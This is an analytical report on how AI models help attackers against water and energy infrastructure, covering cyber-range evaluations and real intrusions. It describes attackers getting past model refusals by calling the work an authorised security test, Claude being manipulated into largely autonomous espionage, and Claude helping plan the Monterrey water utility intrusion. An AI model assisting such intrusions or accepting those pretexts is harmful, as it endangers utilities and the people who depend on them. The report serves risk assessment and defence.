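An example with invented numbers shows how help at some stages affects the whole attack. A weak group wants to cause a specific kind of physical damage at a waterworks, and the table gives its chance of succeeding at each of five successive stages.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find an exposed target | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Get into the network | 0.3 | 0.6 |
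| Reach and recognise the industrial equipment | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Understand it and write a working tool | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Produce the intended physical effect | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Whole attack** | **0.027%** | **0.81%** |

The bottom row is the product of the five numbers above it. AI multiplies the group's chance of success by 2 at one stage, 2.5 at another and 6 at a third, which makes the whole attack 30 times as likely to succeed, even though AI does not help with finding the target or producing the physical effect.

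The physical stage still keeps the attack's overall chance of success below 1%. Even if AI made the group certain to succeed at the four earlier stages, the whole attack would work only 5% of the time. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) calls a stage with significant hurdles for attackers a bottleneck, and recommends looking for bottlenecks because they give defenders more opportunity to disrupt an attack.

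A low success rate is less reassuring when the group can easily make many attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it can expect 0.27 successes without AI and about eight with it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from about 24% to more than 99.9%. AI also increases the number of attempts that reach the physical stage from about five to 162. Most of those 162 will not produce the damage the group wanted, but an intruder who gets that far can probably still stop a pump or lock out the staff.

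Experts have less room to improve, since a team that already succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate, however good the model. But that team may still do more harm with its improvement than the weak group does with its thirtyfold one.

Multiplying the numbers in this way assumes that the stages are independent, so that success at one does not change the odds at the next. This assumption is probably false for real utilities, because one that leaves a default password on its firewall is likely to have left one on its PLC. Murray and colleagues instead ask for the chance of success at each stage given success at the stage before, and these chances can be multiplied even if the stages are linked.

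If the numbers are instead averages over all utilities, the result can be very different when the same utilities are weak at several stages. In the most extreme case, the same badly run 5% of utilities would let the group through every stage, and the attack would succeed 5% of the time with or without AI. Such links make an attack more likely to succeed than multiplying the numbers suggests, and they make AI's contribution smaller. Links between stages can also make success less likely, as when a clumsy break-in alerts the staff and makes every later stage harder.

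The attempts may also succeed or fail together. If one contractor set up all 1,000 waterworks in the same way, a method that fails at the first will probably fail at the rest, and one that works could work at hundreds. The average number of successful attacks could still be eight, but a government would have to plan for the possibility of hundreds.

### Was scarce knowledge the real protection?

Some argue that utilities were safe mainly because few attackers understood industrial equipment, and that AI models have now made that understanding available to everyone. Others argue that AI only speeds up the exploitation of weaknesses that utilities should have fixed years ago.

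The argument that scarce knowledge limits attacks on industrial systems is older than current AI models. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) explained that unusual designs, proprietary protocols and the mixture of IT and OT made these systems hard to attack, and that machine learning might change this. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) supports the argument with two attacks on Israeli targets. In one, at a food producer, an intruder forced open valves in the refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Sending commands to a controller has been easy for years, but this intruder also understood refrigeration well enough to choose commands that would wreck the compressors.

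The other attack used ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants. Its makers finished the part that spreads through USB sticks. The part meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure only added text to a file, and an error elsewhere made the malware delete itself before it reached that step. The makers evidently had ordinary programming skills but lacked industrial ones. An AI model that supplied the missing knowledge could have made ZionSiphon dangerous.

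The Monterrey intrusion is weaker evidence that this is starting to happen than Help Net Security suggests. The hacker learned from Claude that a gateway was important, but recognising a gateway takes far less knowledge than predicting what will destroy a compressor, and Dragos found no evidence that the hacker got past the gateway's login. Hultquist's claim that industrial knowledge is now available on demand is convincing for product manuals and protocols, but less so for the habits and defects of a particular plant, many of which, as Slayton pointed out, nobody has written down.

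Plenty of evidence supports the other account. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) concluded that the organisations that suffered most had paid too little attention to the security of their control systems, mostly to save money. Attackers could falsify the fuel levels shown for tanks at American petrol stations because the gauges were online without a password. In Taiwan, a student stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by imitating the railway's emergency radio signal, using equipment he had bought online and settings from an accomplice. The railway had reportedly not changed those settings in 19 years, and their obscurity gave it little protection.

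Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that AI makes attackers faster and extends their reach, but that the underlying problems are the same: exposed equipment, difficult patching and systems that cannot simply be switched off. Dragos also found that current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. If so, the remedies are the ones that utilities have been advised to adopt for years.

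This account is right about the remedies but understates the change. Inglis said that the flaws behind the 2026 attacks on American waterworks had been known for years, and that utilities had left them unfixed because they were minor and awkward to exploit. Ignoring such a flaw is a reasonable risk when each attack takes a skilled person a week, but not when a model can do the work in an afternoon. CBINEWS reported that there was no evidence by mid-August that those attackers had used AI, so ignoring the flaws was apparently already too risky without it.

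The two accounts apply to different kinds of harm. AI makes crude disruption easier by helping attackers exploit neglected weaknesses at many places. Planned physical damage also requires local knowledge, which models supply much less well than general knowledge of the process. Proctor told Greig that the reconnaissance in the Siemens case was the first half of an operation and that the second half "is cheap once the first half is done". That is probably true for an attacker who wants to stop a pump. But the team that blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 had already completed its reconnaissance when it tried and failed to disable the grid's protective relays.

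## What tests on simulated networks and industrial systems show

The waterworks example used invented probabilities. Researchers estimate real ones by letting AI agents attack test networks and recording how far they get. In April 2026, the best model sometimes completed an attack on a weakly defended company network. By December, two models had taken over a much better defended one in every run that was not cut short. Researchers have published far less about attacks on industrial equipment.

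### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defences. It usually consists of virtual machines, which are computers imitated in software, with accounts, files and weaknesses like those of a real organisation. Researchers give an AI agent a machine with access to this network, a set of common hacking tools and a goal, such as copying data from a protected database. The agent tries something, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it reaches the goal or runs out of its allotted resources.

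The budget is normally measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A hundred million tokens is roughly several hundred novels. No model can take in that much at once, so the software around it, often called a harness or scaffold, condenses earlier parts of the run as it goes.

Researchers can count how many attacks an agent completes, or how many steps it finishes before it gets stuck. The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates the theft of data from a company, has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). An agent that stops at step 20 has not completed the attack, but a more skilled person might be able to continue from there.

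Small errors add up over a long attack. If any failed step ended the run, an agent that got each step right 96% of the time would finish all 32 steps in about 27% of runs, and one that got each step right 98% of the time would do so in about 52%. Real agents can try again after a mistake, so these figures understate how often they would finish. But the effect helps explain why models did well at capture-the-flag challenges, which test one skill at a time, long before they could finish a range. It also means that complete attacks can appear suddenly after a modest gain in reliability.

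### The first complete attacks

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after their release. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025.

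Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten runs, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten runs, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

AISI had a second range, called Cooling Tower, that includes OT. Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's IT sections and could not complete it, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking OT.

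AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a month later a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten runs. It also finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. With so few runs, luck could account for much of the difference between three successes and six. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had completed that test before.

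AISI also estimates how long a task a model can complete without help, measured by the time a human expert would need. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. It is hard to tell by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and the longest takes an expert only 12 hours. The human times are also partly guesswork, since AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks.

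### Zero Energy

The designers of the earlier ranges had deliberately left a weak route for the models to find. AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, without one. It imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's NCSC helped review the design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated security software on the machines. The agent started without a login and had to recover a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the research part of the network, which would give it control of the Windows systems there.

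AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

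GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but it may not always succeed. A model with an 80% success rate would succeed in all twelve attempts about 7% of the time. However, luck cannot plausibly explain the difference between Sol and the two Astra models.

The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Headlines about a break-in that took five hours and cost $50 referred to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Even at that model's median price, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000, less than 4% of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline paid.

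Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour matters because a model that only recognises familiar weaknesses can do little against a network whose owners have already fixed them. Thesis9 points out that some coverage compared breaking into a network with building one when it claimed that the model had done in hours what took people months. AISI has not published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy.

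### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

OpenAI rates its models for dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking, one level below the top rating, "Critical". A model qualifies as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish when a person gives it only a general goal.

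GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive the rating, according to an announcement quoted by the security news site OODA Loop. OpenAI then gave the rating to both of its GPT-6.2 models in November. AISI considers that its results support the rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, particularly the condition about carrying out a complete attack from a general goal.

In the rating "Critical cyber capability", *Critical* refers to the level of danger and has no special connection with critical infrastructure. A model can receive the rating by taking over a research company's office network, so this does not imply that evaluators tested it on a power station's systems.

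*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the AI security testing company Irregular, concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI also called its range, Zero Energy, hardened, yet GPT-6 Astra got through it in every completed run. The two evaluators probably mean different things by "hardened". AISI had switched off one of Windows' stronger protections for stored passwords because it did not work well on virtual machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Zero Energy was therefore harder to attack than many real company networks but easier than the best-protected ones. OpenAI's threshold depends on where between those two levels of protection a target starts to count as hardened.

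### Which tests included industrial equipment

Zero Energy contains no energy equipment, despite its name. The table compares it with the other tests, including two on substations and PLCs described earlier in the discussion of how useful AI is at each stage.

| Test | Target | Industrial equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company network | None | 6 of 10 runs, newer Mythos Preview |
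| Cooling Tower | Network with an industrial control system | Simulated | 3 of 10 runs, newer Mythos Preview |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | None | 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| CritBench | Digital substations | Simulated | Models read files well but often failed to change settings |
| PLCBench | Four commercial PLCs | Real controllers, simulated processes | Agents caused and held a harmful state in 75 runs |

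Cooling Tower is the only one of these in which an agent had to work through an IT network and then attack an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. The three successful runs show that a model can move from the IT network to the control system and attack it without a person's help. This matters because the Monterrey hacker failed to get from IT to OT. But the result comes from one small range with one design, and the methods that worked there may not work at another plant.

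PLCBench tests the attack on the controllers more realistically because it uses commercial products, but its agents did not have to get through an office network first. No test in the table combines a well-protected office network, real controllers and a physical process that can break.

Such a test is possible in principle. The US energy laboratory NLR has a range that connects full-size power grid equipment to simulated networks, so engineers can try out attacks and defences without endangering the real grid. NLR's *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range* says the range can faithfully reproduce a modern energy system. Running an AI agent there twelve times would be much harder than doing so on virtual machines, which can be reset in seconds after each attack, and the agent might damage expensive equipment.

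### Frenos's test of attack plans

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study of ten models and their ability to plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. It included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to put together the steps that would achieve a given objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported the success rates:

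| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

A model might correctly write that an intruder at the waterworks should raise the set point, silence the alarm and lock out the operator, but the plan doesn't show whether the commands will work on that PLC. PLCBench gives some idea of the gap between a plan and its effect, since agents there often changed a relevant value and still failed to cause the intended harm. On a live plant, an agent following a good plan could also fail at many points before it changed any value.

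Frenos also sells security testing to the industries it studied, so it benefits when they are worried about security. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but they are hard to check because Frenos did not name the models. Other researchers cannot repeat the tests on the same models or tell whether the three best are publicly available.

The ranking is also odd, because the best foreign open-weight model outscored three models that Frenos classed as frontier. It may have been better at planning. But if Frenos counted refusals as failures, the frontier models may have scored badly because their developers had trained them not to help. Their scores would then not be a good measure of what they could do for someone who got past the refusals. For utilities, the 36.2% is arguably more worrying than the 90%, because anyone can download the model that scored it.

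### What the tests leave out

None of AISI's ranges had human defenders. In the April tests, agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy had automated security software, but nobody investigated its warnings or removed the intruder. A security team would have had most of a day to notice the median GPT-6.2 Astra run and almost two days to notice the median GPT-6 Astra run.

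Models also seem to have improved least at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. Its evasion score was barely higher, at 52% compared with 51%, and a range without defenders does not test that skill.

The test had no defenders, so its results are a poor guide to an attack on a large grid operator with analysts on duty at night. They may be a better guide to an attack on a small water utility. Intruders spent months in the Polish heat plant's network, and many American waterworks have no one whose job is to look for intruders, so the lack of defenders in the test matters less for them.

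The tests also gave the agents an advantage in starting access. AISI's two earlier ranges assume that an attacker is already inside the network. On Zero Energy the agent was supposed to break in, but a misconfigured router let it disguise its traffic as internal and reach protected systems directly. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards this as equivalent to starting with a foothold. AISI plans to test the next version from separate starting points outside and inside the network. *AgentCyberRange*, a set of ranges from June 2026, does require an agent to find a target's exposed systems, break in and then spread to other machines. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) concluded that the models of the time were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". The Astra models may have changed that, but the Zero Energy test cannot show whether they have.

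How much the head start matters again depends on the target. At the Polish wind farms, the attackers needed only a password to get through the firewall. At Aliquippa, the controller was connected directly to the internet. An agent skilled at the later stages of an attack would have found it easy to break in at both sites.

AISI also tested the OpenAI models without the safeguards that make them refuse to help with hacking, a version the public does not get. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still succeeds, and an attacker can rephrase a refused request, though he may have to do so many times during a long attack while the company monitors his account. The results without safeguards therefore apply most directly to people who do not have to get past OpenAI's safeguards: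 its own staff, anyone who steals the model, and everyone else once an open-weight model is equally good. The University of Toronto worm already used an open-weight model from 2025, so no developer was in a position to refuse requests.

Simulated physics is a more lasting problem. A simulation contains only the behaviour that its designers thought of and had time to program, so it usually lacks the defects of a particular plant. Those defects can make an attack fail, or occasionally make it much worse than the attacker intended, and the simulation will not show which would happen. A real plant can also suffer from an attack that a range would count as a failure. Sabin notes that unexpected network traffic can disrupt industrial systems, so even an unsuccessful attempt could interrupt a service.

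### Why the tests may understate ability

The agents in these tests also worked under handicaps. AISI's time estimates rely on a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and AISI says both make the models look weaker than they are. Without the cap, the models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. On the ranges, the models had 100 million tokens and were still improving when they ran out. A state trying to break into a particular power company would use more tokens than that if it needed them.

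Improving the software around a model, known as its harness, can matter as much as improving the model. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reported that the American defence contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live network and only Claude Mythos completed the whole attack. A cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the others. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because attackers use a model together with tools and a harness. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and uses the report to call for faster investment in AI for attack and defence, so its wording warrants a little caution. But the result fits the substation tests, where ready-made tools also helped the models a great deal. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, likewise told Sabin that his company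 had used a fairly simple setup and that a more capable harness could have given the models "more of an edge".

If this is right, a ranking of models is a less reliable guide to the danger than it appears. A mediocre open-weight model with tools written by an industrial expert may be a greater threat to a substation than the best hosted model without such tools.

AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", Thesis9 reports. That is fair for the ability to get through an undefended IT network, since a person steering the agent, a larger token budget or better tools could only help. It does not extend to physical damage, because more tokens will not give the agent local knowledge of a plant or keep it running once a defender disconnects it. The limits on human help, budget and tools mostly held the models back in getting through the network, where they were already strong.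 The lack of defenders and the simulated physics made other parts of the attack easier, and nobody has yet shown that the models are strong in those parts.

### Autonomy and uplift

All of these tests measure what AI can do alone. To measure uplift, or how much AI helps a human attacker, researchers would have to give similar people the same target and let only some of them use AI, while the others relied on manuals, search engines and ordinary hacking tools. AISI did not measure uplift from the Astra models, according to Zorz, and Frenos tested only models.

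A complete beginner would probably get nowhere on Zero Energy without help. With GPT-6.2 Astra, no safeguards and the same starting access, he would need only to state the goal and pay about $168, so almost the whole result is uplift. A skilled team might have got in anyway, whether faster or slower, and its benefit would be the days of work saved. AISI's estimate that The Last Ones would take a human 20 hours gives a rough idea of that saving on an easy target.

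It is unclear how much AI agents help even beginners attack industrial systems. A novice with an agent could probably stop a badly protected pump, but activists have done that without AI, so the uplift might be small. A novice could not plan a precise attack on a treatment process alone, and a good experiment would have to test whether he could carry one out with an agent. The US Department of Energy's testing tool, Stormbreaker, could help. It lets a user change one component at a time, such as the model, its instructions or its tools, and make a scenario steadily harder until the AI fails. A utility could use it to compare an agent that has the plant's drawings with one that does not. If the agent's success depends mostly on the drawings, the utility would improve its safety more by protecting its engineering files than by worrying about the next model.

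## AI in real intrusions at water and energy operators

In a test, researchers know that an AI agent carried out the attack because they started the agent themselves. After a real intrusion, investigators find changed passwords, altered files and perhaps a stopped pump. A person working without AI could have caused any of these, so investigators need other evidence to establish that the attacker used AI.

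The best evidence that an attacker used AI is the attacker's own working files, especially any that record instructions to a model and its replies. If the model was hosted, its developer can find the same exchanges in its records. Investigators who have only a script can look for signs that a model wrote it, as CERT Polska did with the wiper at the Polish manufacturing company. Those signs are weaker evidence because models learned to program from code that people wrote, and even a correct judgement about one script reveals little about who planned the rest of the attack. When officials say that attackers used AI but publish no files, outsiders have to decide how far to trust the officials. Speed and scale alone prove very little, since the 2023 Unitronics campaign reached dozens of sites without any known use of AI.

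### The water utility in Monterrey

The best-documented case at a utility is in Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole official data and civilian records. Gambit Security recovered a large amount of material from the attacks in late February and published its findings in April. One of the victims was the Monterrey area's municipal water and drainage utility, so Gambit asked Dragos to help analyse that intrusion. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports 11 government victims in addition to the utility.

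Dragos examined more than 350 artifacts (files and other traces of the attack), most of which were malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and correct the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and produce structured text in Spanish. The main tool Claude wrote was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as collecting passwords and moving between machines. Another program, for controlling compromised computers remotely, went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. All of this relied on techniques described publicly online. Dragos was struck mainly by the speed, since Claude did in hours what would traditionally take days or weeks.

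The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude came across a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between OT and the office systems and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Although the attacker had not mentioned industrial systems, Claude identified the server's purpose, rated it an important target and noticed that a single password protected it. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled likely passwords from factory defaults and information about the utility, and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had breached the OT, so there is no reason to think that the intrusion affected anyone's water.

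The attacker asked Claude to survey the whole internal network, without specifically asking it to look for the gateway. Any thorough survey would have listed the gateway server, so Claude's contribution was to explain why that server mattered.

The attacker remains unknown, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks. Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated and disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

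Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new capability against industrial systems, and its investigations have not found anyone using AI that can disrupt infrastructure by itself. It is more concerned about the number of potential attackers. Far more people know how to attack office networks than industrial systems, and a model that points out industrial equipment can lead some of them to target it.

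This argument seems right, but the case supports only part of it. Claude led the attacker to a login page, but he couldn't get past it because the password was neither a factory default nor easy to guess. Nobody knows whether the model would have helped him beyond that point. The estimate of time saved rests on Dragos' experience of how long such work usually takes, since nobody carried out the same intrusion without AI. Dragos also sells software for monitoring industrial networks, which it recommends to utilities as protection against this kind of attacker.

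WaterISAC, which shares threat information among American water utilities, reached a similar view of the case. In *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, it described AI-enabled attacks as "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated", but thought they already made common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit. It also noted that the attacker had begun looking for a route into OT within hours of entering the office network. Utilities that rely on noticing intruders before they find the industrial equipment therefore have less time than they used to.

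### The warning about Siemens controllers

The Monterrey attacker came across industrial equipment by chance, but on 19 August 2026 the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned of attackers who were looking for it. They were using internet scanning services to find poorly protected Siemens S7 controllers in the United States, and they used AI to write scripts to attack them from public information. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies listed manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings as the main targets. The controllers at risk included versions that Siemens makes for safety systems, so a successful attacker might be able to interfere with equipment meant to prevent accidents.

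The agencies thought the attackers were probably preparing for later action. According to the advisory, the attackers were testing and refining their methods on specific controller models and reading data from the controllers to understand the plants they run. They had also written data to some controllers, which the agencies interpreted as possible reconnaissance, testing or pre-positioning. The agencies described the damage such access could cause but reported no case of it.

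This interpretation is plausible, but the same behaviour would also fit less ambitious plans. Activists who want to switch off a pump and film the result also have to find out which controllers respond to their scripts. A state's interest would be easier to infer if the attackers had spent months at a few important sites, but the advisory names no sites.

The agencies' evidence for AI's role is also hard to judge. Their account of the attackers' methods includes none of the scripts and no explanation of how the agencies know that a model wrote them. They may have good reasons for withholding this. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and if it had watched the attackers use a model, it would probably not want them to know. Five agencies are also unlikely to have put their names to a guess. But "AI-generated" could describe a whole tool or a few lines in one that a person wrote, and the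 attackers would have relied on AI much less in the second case. A competent programmer using the same free software library could have written the scripts without a model.

The August advisory doesn't name a culprit. Greig reported that several of the agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, neither of which had replied when the article appeared. Federal agencies had said in July that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting controllers from Siemens and other manufacturers, but the August advisory describes the Siemens activity only as one part of a wider threat. Anyone who scans the internet can find exposed controllers, so several groups could have been targeting the same ones.

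### The attacks on American waterworks

The warning came while American officials were still investigating the summer's attacks on water utilities, so it was easy to assume that AI was behind those attacks too.

The first attacks to become public were in Minnesota, where hackers targeted more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July (Cybersecurity Dive). Sources told reporters of attacks in at least a dozen states (CBS News, *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). The FBI publicly confirmed at least seven (OPB, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers had targeted in July, most commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*). That count does not show how many of the attempts succeeded.

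The attackers reached PLCs and operator screens, with varying effects. In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, a pumping station failed overnight. Officials told residents to boil their water and lifted the advice within hours, after tests showed it was safe. Operators at two sites in New Jersey temporarily lost remote monitoring and control of their equipment, but staff switched to manual operation and customers noticed nothing. Some utilities elsewhere lost pressure or had flooding. CISA did not consider any of this a significant disruption, though it had earlier reported that some utilities were operating manually for sustained periods, which is a considerable burden for a waterworks with two or three employees.

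The attackers mostly locked staff out of the PLCs, according to an alert CISA issued during the attacks. Lockouts are a nuisance that operators notice quickly. On 22 July, a few days before the Minnesota attacks, federal agencies warned of a more dangerous tactic. They said Iranian hackers had tampered with the programs in PLCs so that equipment could become unsafe without alerting the staff, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An attacker who did this at a treatment plant might conceal a dangerous level of chemicals.

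Officials suspect groups linked to Iran, which the United States and Israel had been bombing since February, but they have not formally blamed anyone. A group that calls itself APT Iran claimed the Minnesota attacks and said it was working with CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the Unitronics campaign. It also claimed to have access to power grids and telecommunications networks. Activists have reason to exaggerate such claims, and Minnesota officials were not sure that one group had carried out all the attacks in their state.

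Reports conflict on whether the attackers used AI. CBINEWS wrote in mid-August that there was no evidence of it, and explained that most victims were small systems whose PLCs were online with default or weak passwords. A CPO Magazine article on CISA's count of more than 100 systems suggests otherwise. Its summary of CISA's findings adds that attackers "frequently use AI tools to generate malicious scripts for initial access".

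That sentence probably comes from the Siemens advisory, which the magazine seems to have combined with the other warning. It closely resembles the advisory, in which the agencies wrote that attackers were using AI to generate scripts for initial access, among other purposes. It also follows a general remark that most attacks are opportunistic, and it paraphrases CISA, which the article quotes directly elsewhere. Cybersecurity Dive reported the two warnings separately and mentioned AI only in connection with the Siemens campaign.

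Sabin connected the Siemens warning to the water attacks more loosely, noting that the same kind of device had played a key role in the attacks. The hackers in those attacks had added Siemens controllers to their targets in the preceding months. Shared equipment is a good reason for investigators to look for a connection, but weak evidence that one exists.

No public evidence shows that AI played a part in the water attacks, though the attackers may have used it. A model could have sorted their scan results or written a script to change passwords at 30 utilities in a night, and neither use of AI would leave a trace on a PLC. But the attackers didn't need AI, since activists had done much the same to exposed American water facilities two years earlier. The attacks are better evidence of how much disruption is possible without AI than of what AI adds.

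### A reported shutdown in Britain

The Telegraph reported on 22 August 2026 that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. This happened around the time the attacks on American waterworks began. According to Sabin's summary of the report, the shutdown did not affect Britain's wider power supply.

Very little else is public. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin that the type of plant and the devices the hackers reached were unknown. Without knowing the devices, it is difficult to tell whether the hackers stopped the plant or its operators shut it down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021. If the hackers did stop it, the plant was offline for far longer than the hour-long blackout near Kyiv in 2016, though apparently no customers lost power. Mueller had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were responsible for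 the American and British incidents.

There is no public evidence that AI was used in this case either. Sabin discussed the shutdown in an article about AI and infrastructure attacks, but the article's evidence of AI use came from the Siemens advisory and experts' general remarks.

### Attacks that agents carried out largely on their own

Attackers have given AI more of the work when their aim was to steal data. In *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said the group had manipulated Claude into carrying out the intrusions "with minimal human oversight" instead of just giving advice. Because Anthropic could observe how its own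 model was used, its report is strong evidence of what Claude did. Other researchers noted that the campaign still required a lot of human work. Nobody reported any physical effect, and the attackers do not appear to have sought one.

A more autonomous AI attack targeted Taiwan's government in July 2026. Dream, an Israeli security company, found the attackers' workspace in an online archive of nearly 1,400 files. According to Dream's account, quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, the attackers set up a team of AI agents with two freely available programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. They got past the models' refusals by describing the work as an authorised security test. The agents corrected their own mistakes and searched published research for techniques that suited their targets.

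*The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by another security company, Tenable, dates the operation to 1–4 July and describes 12 waves, with up to eight agents working in parallel. The agents started from a single government web portal and mapped 21 connected systems. They then generated likely passwords from employees' identifiers, got into 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack in August without blaming a state.

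CBINEWS reported that the agents went on to compromise Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream, as quoted by CyberScoop, said only that the attackers extended the operation to these organisations by "scanning them all in parallel" for misconfigurations and exploitable flaws. A scan can precede an intrusion, but it does not itself give access. The evidence shows that AI agents broke into government computers and looked for ways into energy companies, but not that they got into any of those companies, let alone into OT.

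The agents also had more human help than some headlines suggested, including SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. Kevin Surace of the security company TokenCore pointed out that people chose the targets, set the goals and assembled the software. He and Tenable both considered "near-autonomous" a better description. Dream added that a system like this needs careful tuning to work.

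Tenable nevertheless concluded that the barrier to such attacks was collapsing, partly because another Chinese-speaking hacker, apparently working alone, had built a similar system with Hermes and a model from DeepSeek. Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found his files after he accidentally exposed them. But his agents mainly scanned for weaknesses, and he carried out the break-ins behind his confirmed thefts by hand. His case shows that one person can automate the search for victims, but is weaker evidence that one person can automate the whole attack.

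The attackers in the Taiwan case wrote to one another in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, and their choice of targets resembled earlier Chinese espionage. Tenable thought the most likely culprit was a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker, with the state itself only slightly less likely. It also considered whether someone had planted the clues. Dream is the only company to have published an analysis of the archive, so the technical account and the case against China both depend on that analysis.

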